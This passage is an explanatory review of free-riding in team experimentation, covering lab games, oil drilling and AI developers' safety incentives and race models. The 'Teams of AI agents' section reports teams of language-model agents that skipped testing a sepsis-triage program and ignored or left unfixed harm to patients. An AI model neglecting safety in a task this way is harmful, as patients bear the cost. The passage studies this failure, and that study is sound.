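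When both members could choose their effort, some of them delayed in a way that resembled this prediction. In two other versions, only one member could choose, and the experimenters set the other's effort in advance, either in every period or only shortly before the deadline. A purely strategic player should respond to a partner's schedule the same way whether the partner or the experimenter has set it. Behaviour in these versions suggested instead that the delay came from concern for the other person. Perhaps people are reluctant to work much more, or much less, than a partner who is free to choose.

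Teams can also be late because they fail to do what they had intended. *When Teams Fail to Self-Regulate* (2018) examined this in 209 student debating teams that had to prepare a written assignment and an oral debate by set dates. It defines team procrastination as unplanned and irrational delay that the team itself expects to regret. For example, a team meets to work on an assignment and ends up chatting about something else. Teams delayed more if their members generally tended to procrastinate. Teams that delayed more were under more stress, and the more stressed teams performed worse.

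Bonatti and Hörner's prediction concerns deliberate delay, so none of this bears on it directly. But failures of self-control make late work in real teams hard to interpret, since they and deliberate delay can both end in a rush before the deadline. Researchers could tell the two apart by ensuring that the person delaying gains nothing from the partner's success. Deliberate delay should then disappear, while delay caused by poor self-control should continue.

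### Free-riding on trials that everyone can see

The laboratory evidence of free-riding is stronger for games in which players can see one another's choices. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people in Sydney play the game of Keller and colleagues, in which a player gains only information from another's success. They played in groups of two or three and could see one another's choices and results. The safe option paid 10 points a second. A good risky option paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, a bad one paid nothing, and the two were equally likely. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

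In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member, so members could learn from one another. In the others, each member's risky option was good or bad independently, so there was nothing to learn by watching. The comparison matters because people often explore too little even when they play alone, as Hoelzemann and Klein note from an experiment by Hudja and Woods, so low use of the risky option would not by itself show free-riding.

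| | Pairs who could learn from each other | Pairs who could not | Threes who could learn from each other | Threes who could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky option when theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time when exactly one player was using it | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Games in which a player, having left it, never went back | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

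The first row covers the range in which a lone player would continue but somebody in a group should free-ride. For a pair, this range is a 23 to 34 per cent chance of a good option. Players who could learn from each other used the risky option much less in that range, yet earned more.

Some of their restraint was not strategic, because they also used the risky option less at higher odds, where in theory everyone should use it. In pairs, the difference was larger in the range where players gain by free-riding, as predicted, but in groups of three it was not reliably larger.

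The players also failed to reach the best equilibrium, in which threats would have kept everyone experimenting until the chance fell to 23 per cent. Instead, they switched back and forth, and often one experimented while the others watched. This looks more like the equilibria in which players take turns.

In theory, everyone should also stop for good at 23 per cent. Few games lasted long enough to test this, but in those that did, players who could learn from each other still spent between a third and a half of their time on the risky option. Brütt reports that Kwon also found groups persisting at odds where, in theory, they should have stopped. One possible reason is that people revise their beliefs too slowly, as the students in Amsterdam did, so they are still hopeful when, by Bayes' rule, they should have given up.

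Groups of three experimented more in total than pairs. Before the first success, about 1.6 players in a group of three were using the risky option at any time, compared with 1.2 in a pair. This does not contradict the finding in *Collaborating* that larger groups are slower, because these players could see each other's choices and did not share a prize.

The two software laboratories might have wasted less time if one of them had been the obvious one to go first. *Be My Guinea Pig*, a working paper by Boyce, Bruner and McKee, reports on a game of this kind. Hoelzemann and Klein describe the published version as having two players and two periods, with both players knowing which of them gave up less by trying the risky option. When only one player tried it in the first period, that player was the one the theory predicted at least 96 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that the laboratories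 could divide the work unevenly if everyone already regarded one of them as responsible.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have also begun to experiment on teams of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

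One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. A second job was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. On this job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

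Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents in a team leave undone what each would have done alone. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The evidence is weaker for the news program, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts.

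This differs from the free-riding in Bonatti and Hörner's models, because the agents shared a goal and gained nothing by working less. They mostly kept to the tasks the manager gave them, as their training encourages, and nobody was assigned to make sure the whole program was safe. They also were not working on something that might prove impossible while waiting for news of a breakthrough.

The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a designated safety lead, a coder with authority to change anyone's work. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The safety lead resembles the single laboratory that does all the searching in one equilibrium of *Collaborating*, but the lead works because checking the whole program has become its task. The experiment therefore does not directly support the theory of hidden effort, though it does show that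 a team can neglect safety even when no member gains by doing so.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

Oil companies have stronger reasons to free-ride. Drilling is expensive, and because deposits tend to cluster, a company can learn about its own chances from wells on nearby sites. But companies can see one another drilling, so studies of oil exploration test free-riding on information rather than situations where effort is hidden.

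*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) examines 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the United States government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company lost its lease if it had not begun to explore within five years. A well took about three months to drill, and only half of the explored sites were worth developing.

They work through the decision for two neighbouring firms, using typical figures in 1972 dollars. A firm could expect to make $3.65 million by drilling, so at an interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter, waiting three months cost it about $36,500. If its neighbour drilled first, the firm might learn that its own site was not worth drilling. An exploratory well cost $1.5 million and had an even chance of finding nothing useful, so this information was worth roughly $750,000. The firm would therefore be indifferent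 between drilling and waiting if its neighbour had about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in any quarter. If both firms drill with that probability, there is about a 15 per cent chance that neither does so until the last quarter. The theory predicts scattered drilling dates and a rush at the end.

The records show both. The table gives the share of still-undrilled leases that companies drilled each year, in areas with few leases and in areas with many.

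| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with up to 10 leases | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| Areas with more than 20 leases | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Companies never drilled on 24 per cent of the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each. Hendricks and Porter argue that if neighbours had coordinated, they would have finished sooner in areas with fewer leases. But the pattern was much the same in areas with fewer leases as in those with more, though companies in some of the smallest areas may have coordinated.

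A rush before a deadline could have other causes, such as companies waiting for a better oil price, but prices barely changed during most of the period. More direct evidence suggests that companies were learning from one another. In the first year, a company was more likely to drill if it had paid a lot for the lease. Over time, its bid predicted drilling less well and the results of nearby wells mattered more. There is also some evidence of less delay where one company held many of the leases in an area, as one would expect if it kept more of the benefit of its own discoveries.

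Neighbours can also have a reason to hurry. Lin (*Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, 2019) points out that companies in the Gulf may compete to extract the same oil as well as wait for each other's information, so the speed of drilling there could reflect both motives. This is less of a problem in British waters, where the rules divide the profit from a shared reservoir among the companies whose areas it crosses.

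*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimates the cost of free-riding from records of British North Sea drilling between 1964 and 1990. Companies could keep the results of an exploratory well confidential for about five years, but the results often leaked. The estimates imply a 64 per cent chance that a company learned a rival's result. Companies could see one another's choices but only some of the results, so the industry is closer to the model of Renault and colleagues than to either of Bonatti and Hörner's.

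Hodgson then simulated how the companies would have behaved under other conditions. Removing the incentive to wait for rivals brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's total surplus by 52 per cent. Letting companies see all of one another's results, while keeping the incentive to wait unchanged, raised the surplus by 24 per cent, because they wasted fewer wells on poor areas.

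Any real change to the confidentiality rules would affect both the incentive to wait and the waste. Of the policies Hodgson tried, publishing every result immediately gave the largest gain, 28 per cent, but keeping results secret for seven and a half years was also better than the actual rule. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that companies are right on average about how fast their rivals will explore, so they are better evidence that the cost of waiting was large than of its exact size.

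Evidence of free-riding in fracking is mixed. Hodgson reports that Steck found substantial free-riding among companies that were unsure how best to use the technique. Covert found that companies facing the same kind of uncertainty did not actively experiment with it. Free-riding could explain Covert's result, but so could a failure to see the value of experiments.

### Uneven adoption of new technology

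The bad-news model predicts that even identical firms will adopt a risky technology at different times if they cannot see one another's use of it. In support, Bonatti and Hörner cite Covert's work on fracking, as well as the uneven adoption of hybrid corn and other innovations across American states. The state figures come from a 2007 study by Skinner and Staiger, who suggested barriers to information as a possible cause.

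State averages are a poor test of this prediction. If thousands of farmers in every state each chose a starting date at random, early and late adopters would balance out and the state averages would be nearly the same. Random choice could produce large differences between states only if a few people in each state decided for everyone, or if people copied their neighbours. Users of most of these innovations were also probably waiting for evidence of benefits rather than for an accident that would prove the technology bad.

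The fracking evidence has a similar weakness, because regulators encourage companies to share information about their methods. Data on individual firms would be more useful, especially if the data included what each firm believed about the danger and what it knew about its rivals. A laboratory test would be simpler. Participants could choose in secret when to adopt a risky option, but everyone would see every accident. Along the way, they could report how likely they thought the option was to be bad.

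### Which predictions have had a direct test

| Prediction | Direct test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with hidden effort do less than is best for the group | Brütt | Supported, but first-round effort was well above the prediction |
| They put off the work | Brütt; Goerg and colleagues | Effort came early in the first study; delay in the second seemed to come from concern for the partner |
| Seeing effort makes partners awaiting a breakthrough work less at first | Brütt | Not supported; they seemed to work more |
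| A larger group with hidden effort is slower | None | Unknown |
| A deadline helps if the project may be impossible | None | Unknown; the experiments had deadlines but did not vary them |
| Firms that hide their use of a risky technology adopt it at different times and come to disagree | None | Unknown; adoption data are at best loosely consistent |
| Players free-ride on trials they can see | Hoelzemann and Klein; Hendricks and Porter; Hodgson | Supported in the laboratory and in the oil industry |

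The best-supported prediction is therefore the one that does not depend on effort being hidden. The evidence on hidden effort comes mainly from students playing short games for small sums, and students may care more about their partners than rival firms do. If so, firms might behave more like the partners in the theory than the students did, but nobody has measured this.

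## Whether the theory carries over to rival AI developers

The two laboratories looking for a software fix could equally be two AI developers looking for a way to stop their systems deceiving people. Neither can see how hard the other is trying, and both would hear of a published solution. But *Collaborating* also assumes that a success gives every partner the same prize, that everyone recognises it, that it completes the project, and that the work is equally burdensome for each partner. Bonatti and Hörner's bad-news model assumes that an accident harms only the firm that has it. All of these assumptions are doubtful for safety effort at rival AI developers, and some of the predictions change a great deal without them.

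### How much of the prize is shared

A developer that publishes a good safety method helps its rivals, but probably not as much as it helps itself. The developer can use the method sooner, the method already fits its own systems, and it may win customers who care about safety. Suppose a developer's own success is worth 1 to it and a rival's success is worth b, where b is between 0 and 1. The calculations in this extension of *Collaborating* are illustrative, not published results.

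As before, a developer compares doing a little work now with doing it a moment later. The delay costs r(p − c) per unit of work. If a rival succeeds in the meantime, the developer saves the cost c, but it loses the chance that its own work would have come first, which was worth an extra 1 − b. A rival's success during the wait therefore brings a gain of c − (1 − b) instead of c, and the effort that leaves a developer indifferent becomes

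others' total effort = r(1 − c/p) / (c − (1 − b)).

When b is 1, this is the original formula. The table uses the original numbers, with c at 0.25, r at 0.1 and a 50% chance that a solution exists.

| Value of a rival's success (b) | Effort of each of two developers at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1, but falling as they lose hope |
| 0.75 or less | 1 until they give up |

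Even a small advantage from being first makes the search much shorter. If a rival's success is worth 10 per cent less to a developer than its own, the search takes 60 per cent as long. Once the advantage, 1 − b, is as large as c, nobody procrastinates. The long delays in *Collaborating* therefore depend on a discovery being almost as valuable to the developers that didn't make it as to the one that did.

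The developers would still give up too soon. Each stops when the chance of a solution falls to 25 per cent, but at b = 0.75 a success is worth 1.75 to the pair, so a planner would continue until the chance fell to 14 per cent. Under Wu's condition for efficient effort, the two thresholds are equal only if a rival's success is worth nothing to the developer.

Much of the benefit of safety work goes to neither developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to invest in reducing them. In its model of the AI supply chain, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes an extreme case in which the provider of a general-purpose model is not liable for accidents and loses no reputation over them, because it doesn't fully control how other firms adapt and use the model.

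In the example, c is the cost of a year's search as a share of what success is worth to the developer. If success were worth half as much, c would double to 0.5, and at even odds neither developer would search. A developer with no rivals wouldn't search either, so this problem is separate from free-riding, and better monitoring wouldn't solve it.

### What safety effort costs in a race

Besides salaries and electricity, the cost of safety work (c) includes the ground a developer may lose to rivals by moving its best researchers and some computing power from capabilities to safety. Suppose this raises c from 0.25 to 0.4, while a success is still worth the same to everyone (b = 1). When the odds that a solution exists are even, each of two developers then works at 0.05 of its capacity instead of 0.20. They also lose interest when the chance that a solution exists falls to 40 per cent, so their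 chance of ever finding one, if it exists, drops from two thirds to one third.

Any ground one developer loses goes to the other, so it isn't a loss to the pair. A planner would still put the cost at 0.25 and find a solution, if one exists, with probability 6/7. This comparison is rough because the sum for the developers leaves out what each gains when the other slows down.

Competition can therefore raise or lower safety effort. It makes being first with a safety method more valuable, which discourages waiting, but it also raises the cost of the search. If b is 0.75, two developers with a cost of 0.25 search at full capacity. If the cost rises to 0.4, each works at only 0.13, and the advantage from being first would have to be 0.4 to remove the delay.

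Nobody has measured these quantities at AI developers, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how strong the incentive to race would have to be to explain very fast development. In the model, three developers advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, each devoting half of its computing power to capability research, and 69 months if a single rule binds them all and serves their joint interest.

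At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the danger to rivals would, on their own, lead a developer to turn down a delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Fear of losing the race must account for the rest of the 0.083, about nine tenths of it. But Gan assumed the racing speed and then set the strength of the contest to match it, so the result shows only what developers would have to care about if they raced this fast, not what they do care about.

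Gan's model includes a third use of computing power, serving customers. A developer could take resources for safety work from this use and lose revenue instead of its place in the race. How far safety work sets a developer back in the race therefore depends on what the developer gives up to do it.

The developers' costs are unlikely to be equal, and in the model of *Collaborating* a difference matters a great deal. Suppose one developer's cost is 0.25, the other's is 0.4, and both know it. Even alone, the high-cost developer would stop once the probability that a solution exists fell to 40 per cent. Its rival would continue until the probability fell to 25 per cent and, if a solution exists, would have an even chance of finding it along the way. The high-cost developer does better to leave that work to its rival, and the same is true at every earlier stage. It therefore does nothing from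 the beginning, while its rival searches as if it were alone.

The developer with a comfortable lead might end up doing all the work, since losing some ground would harm it least. This arrangement is less likely to succeed if the developers don't know which of them would lose less by doing the work, because each could then hope that the other will do it.

### Whether anyone would recognise a success

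Unlike a fix for a software flaw, which either works or doesn't, a method for keeping AI systems honest might pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system, or it might work for one generation of models and need replacing for the next. In either case, a developer that heard of a rival's discovery would have to keep working, so it would have less reason to wait for one.

Gan treats safety as a growing stock of knowledge instead of a single discovery. A year of safety research at the assumed rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. Because progress doesn't depend on a breakthrough, a year without one doesn't mean that the project is hopeless. Developers could still free-ride on shared knowledge, but the particular decline in effort that Bonatti and Hörner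 found would not occur. If developers could see how much work remained, they would be more like Georgiadis's partners, who work harder as they approach a known goal, but nobody knows where that goal is for AI safety.

Other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety progress is automatic, so the question does not arise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate at which the players learn about safety, but suggests, as an extension, letting that rate depend on their investment. These models can show whether firms will wait for safety research to catch up, but not who will do the research.

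### Accidents that harm everyone

Bonatti and Hörner found that firms test a risky technology too little, but harm to outsiders can reverse this. Suppose that each fire caused by a bad battery costs the firm where it happens 5, as before, but also damages other people's property. The two firms ignore that damage, so they behave as before. At even odds, a planner who counts everybody's losses would want both firms to start testing as long as each fire did less than 17 in damage to outsiders. If it did more, the planner would want no testing, so any testing the firms did would be too much.

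An accident that nobody can undo also removes the benefit of testing. After a battery fire, both firms can go back to the old design, but if an accident destroys both firms, neither can use the lesson. Waiting for a rival to go first offers little protection, because the rival's accident would destroy both.

Suppose two firms each have a future worth 5, and each firm that uses a bad technology causes a fatal accident once a year on average. Using a good one saves 1 a year. A firm that counts only its own loss will use the technology whenever the chance that it is bad is below 20 per cent. Because the two firms together would lose 10, they would do better to wait until the chance was below 10 per cent. When the chance is between 10 and 20 per cent, both firms use the technology, although both would prefer that neither did.

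AI developers probably face both kinds of accident. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, other developers can learn from it, and each may be glad that somebody else deployed that kind of agent first. The original result, that there is too little testing, could apply there. It is not an argument for more testing of systems that might cause an irreversible disaster.

The finding that beliefs drift apart is more robust, as long as accidents would be public and a developer's use of a practice would be private. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to let AI agents change their own company's code without human review. Both start out thinking there is an even chance that the practice is dangerous. If it is, a developer that follows it has one public accident a year on average. One developer adopts the practice for two years and the other does not. Neither knows the other's policy,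 and each thinks there is an even chance that the other has followed the practice all along.

After two years without an accident, the developer that adopted it puts the chance of danger at 7 per cent, while the developer that held back puts it at 36 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, though an outsider might call the first reckless or the second timid. If they told each other what they had been doing, both would estimate 12 per cent. The gap would be wider if developers could conceal some of their accidents, because a rival's silence would then be less reassuring to the developer that held back.

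### Secrecy in models of AI races

Formal models of AI races start from a different problem, in which a competitor that takes more care is less likely to win and a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone. Competitors in these models are not waiting for someone else to make a safety discovery.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of rival AI developers. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. All the teams choose at once, so none sees another's safety level. The paper compares cases that differ in how much the teams know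 about capabilities.

With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a risky winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, although not in every case. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when capabilities are public.

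Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so that a small lead no longer guarantees victory. A parameter called decisiveness measures how much a lead helps. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is above about 6. Rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, and although they still cut corners when they discover they are level, they gain less by it when luck plays a larger part. They therefore disagree with Armstrong and colleagues mainly about how far skill and speed determine who wins.

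Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model in a way that comes close to free-riding on safety. In the basic model, only the winner's safety level affects the risk, but in the extension the loser can also test its technology and cause a disaster. Each state's care then protects its rival as well as itself, and each takes less care. If the states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both safety levels count equally, safety falls to 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's level mattered. This happens even though the model includes no uncertainty about whether safety is achievable.

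In both of these models, each side chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn over time, each seeing how much the other knows. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win but raises the risk of a disaster that harms both states.

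A close race can be safer in this model than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a trailing state that still has a reasonable chance of winning gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. But in the models where states choose only once, a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public, because evenly matched rivals have nothing to gain by waiting. Which kind of model is the better guide for AI depends on whether developers expect to have time to learn before somebody wins.

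*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards are dangerous. In this behavioural experiment, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so they must have been able to see them, and the experiment doesn't show how people behave when safety effort is hidden.

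Stafford and colleagues also show that a partial safety improvement can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is behind the other. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything unless the one behind catches up or either masters the technology. If research lowers the risk to just under 17 per cent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall danger rises. So a shared safety discovery, which only helps in *Collaborating*, could leave AI developers worse off if it made a dangerous system only somewhat safer.

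More competitors usually make the outcome worse, as in *Collaborating*, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and having more firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win.

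Two other models from 2026 examine whether rivals can restrain one another when each learns late what the other has done. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology that never becomes less dangerous as it advances, and each can stop permanently. If a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped, it won't respond in time, so stopping first is pointless. Both firms may then race until a disaster occurs.

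Better monitoring doesn't always help both firms stop early. Each firm would like to stop second, once it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if it can detect that stop quickly. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it as monitoring improves further. Fudenberg and Koh call this free-riding. It resembles procrastination in *Collaborating*, except that each firm delays restraint instead of work.

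*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms hide their latest systems until they deploy them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts, but firms can tolerate more secrecy when the shared danger is greater. Suppose that racing raises a firm's profit by 20 per cent a year, a rival's racing lowers it by 10 per cent a year, and the firms discount the future at 30 per cent. Safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and the yearly rate of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety. Under the paper's conditions, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if that rate is below 5 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, they can do so if systems stay hidden for no more than five months. At 7.5 per cent, the limit is about two years and eight months, and from 10 per cent upwards there is no limit.

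In these models, firms cannot see each other's capabilities or decision to stop, and where they choose a level of safety, they choose it only once. None of the models combines safety effort that stays hidden over time with a discovery that everyone can use. Their conclusions about openness differ partly because they consider revealing different things. Learning that a rival is close behind can lead a developer to cut corners. If a developer can learn that a rival has secretly sped up, it can retaliate, which may deter the rival from speeding up in the first place. Learning that a rival is working hard on safety could tempt a developer to do less itself, as in *Collaborating*.

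Sharing research also has opposite effects depending on its subject. Sharing safety discoveries helps everyone, but it encourages developers to wait for others to make them. Gan finds that if developers published every capability discovery immediately, they would slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

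### What a deadline for safety work would need

A deadline helped the two laboratories only slightly, and only because the date was fixed, success was easy to verify, and each laboratory lost its prize if the date passed. Suppose AI developers agreed not to release a more capable system unless someone had found, by a certain date, a reliable way to detect deception in it. That deadline would have to meet the same three conditions to help.

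The loss would have to fall on every developer, but a ban on new releases would affect them differently. A developer with a popular product might lose little because it could keep that product on the market, and one that was falling behind might even welcome a halt to its rivals' releases. If a single published method would let everyone release, each developer could still leave the search to the others, at least until the deadline approached. Requiring each developer to find its own method would remove that temptation, but it would duplicate work and discourage developers from adopting a better method that a rival had found.

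Deadlines are also harder to set when safety work sets a laboratory back in the race. If this raises c from 0.25 to 0.4, the longest deadline that keeps two laboratories working at full capacity shortens from just over five months to about seven and a half weeks. Their chance of finding a solution in that time, if one exists, falls from 58 to 25 per cent.

Verification may be the greatest difficulty. Under the five-month deadline, two laboratories that start at even odds have about a 29 per cent chance of a real success. If they submit their best attempt even when they fail, and the test wrongly passes one failed attempt in ten, about a fifth of all passes would be mistakes. Developers would have good reason to submit doubtful methods as the deadline approached. A false pass would be worse than a missed deadline, because it would permit the release of a system that nobody had made safe.

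Like the two laboratories, the developers would have to believe from the beginning that the rule would hold. When the date came, they might want both more time and permission to release without a solution. A promise by one developer would not be enough. Gan finds that if a single developer slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a similar problem because each prefers to stop after the other has. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices among the policies that can help in some circumstances, but one for AI developers would have to bind every serious competitor.

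A rule could instead require a minimum amount of safety effort, so nobody would need to recognise a breakthrough. Its benefit might be limited if developers kept racing. Gan assumes, from an illustrative scenario, that racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when each developer spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. If every developer spends 25 per cent, the chance falls to 54 per cent, whereas a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4 per cent. The minimum would also be hard to enforce unless somebody could check how much each developer was spending, and on what.

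## What AI developers can observe of one another's safety work

In late 2026, rival AI developers can read one another's safety papers, test one another's released models and hear about some accidents. But they have no regular figures for the staff, computing power and time their rivals put into safety work, and they see little of what happens to their rivals' models before release.

| | What rivals can see | What mostly stays hidden |
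|---|---|---|
| Inputs: staff, computing power, time | Promises and occasional claims | The amounts |
| Outputs: papers, shared tools, and system cards, which describe the tests and risks of a new model | Whatever the developer publishes | Work it holds back |
| Failures | Accidents that the developer or a victim makes public | Methods it tried and dropped, and accidents it reports only to officials |
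| Internal use of unreleased models | What outside evaluators may publish | Nearly everything else |

### What developers spend

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for keeping information about computing power and training private. This reason is plausible even for safety work, because a rival that knew both the amount and the share of a developer's computing power used for safety could calculate the total.

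Developers make general claims about their safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That could mean 5 per cent or 50, and rivals cannot check which. Plans for future spending are sometimes more precise. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. But this figure does not show how much Anthropic spends on its own safety research.

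OpenAI made the best-known promise about an input to safety work. In July 2023 it set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share.

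The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied by reaffirming a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety measures. This differs from the original promise. If OpenAI's capacity had, for example, grown tenfold since July 2023, a fifth of the 2023 machines would be 2 per cent of the total. If the company had meant a fifth of one year's use of those machines, spread over four years, it would have to commit 0.5 per cent a year. If it had meant a fifth of everything it now has, it would have to commit 20 per cent, or 40 times as much. "Safety measures" might also include the filters that stop customers misusing ChatGPT, which do little to solve the problem the team was set up to work on.

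So even someone with access to OpenAI's computing records would have had to decide what its promise meant before judging whether OpenAI had kept it. Outsiders had no records and had to choose between Leike's account and Altman's.

### What published work says about effort

Published safety work is much easier to observe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how it is supposed to spread, with one company publishing a safety technique and others adopting it. This is the payoff spillover in *Collaborating*. But he also describes a private benefit. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If safety work attracts staff in this way, developers have less reason to wait for one another.

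Published papers are a poor guide to a developer's effort, though, especially when it has published nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a safety problem has a solution and, separately, an even chance that its rival has a full team on the problem rather than nobody. A full team would take a year on average to find and publish a solution if one exists. If the rival publishes nothing for a year, the developer should lower both chances to 41 per cent, but it cannot tell whether the rival is idle or the problem is impossible. Even if the developer were certain that a solution existed, it would still put the chance of a full team at 27 per cent.

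Real developers can learn about one another from more than a single result. They can follow job advertisements, see whose names are on papers, and hire one another's staff. These clues might reveal that a safety team exists, but they would give only a rough idea of how much computing power it has.

### Two public scorecards

Two organisations try to grade what outsiders can see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), released in December 2025, is the third and latest edition of a yearly measure of how open companies are about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Seven of the 13 companies it covers submitted reports on themselves. The researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation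 model developers*, 2025).

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports a mean score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Some of this fall may not reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers also made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. However, IBM is not racing to build the most capable models and probably has less to lose from disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

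A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not necessarily that it has done a lot of safety work. On a question about safety budgets, a company that disclosed a tiny budget would score higher than one that concealed a large budget.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading conduct. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, which campaigns for safer AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The table gives the index's overall scores, where an A is worth 4, and the grades for two of the areas.

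| | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F |
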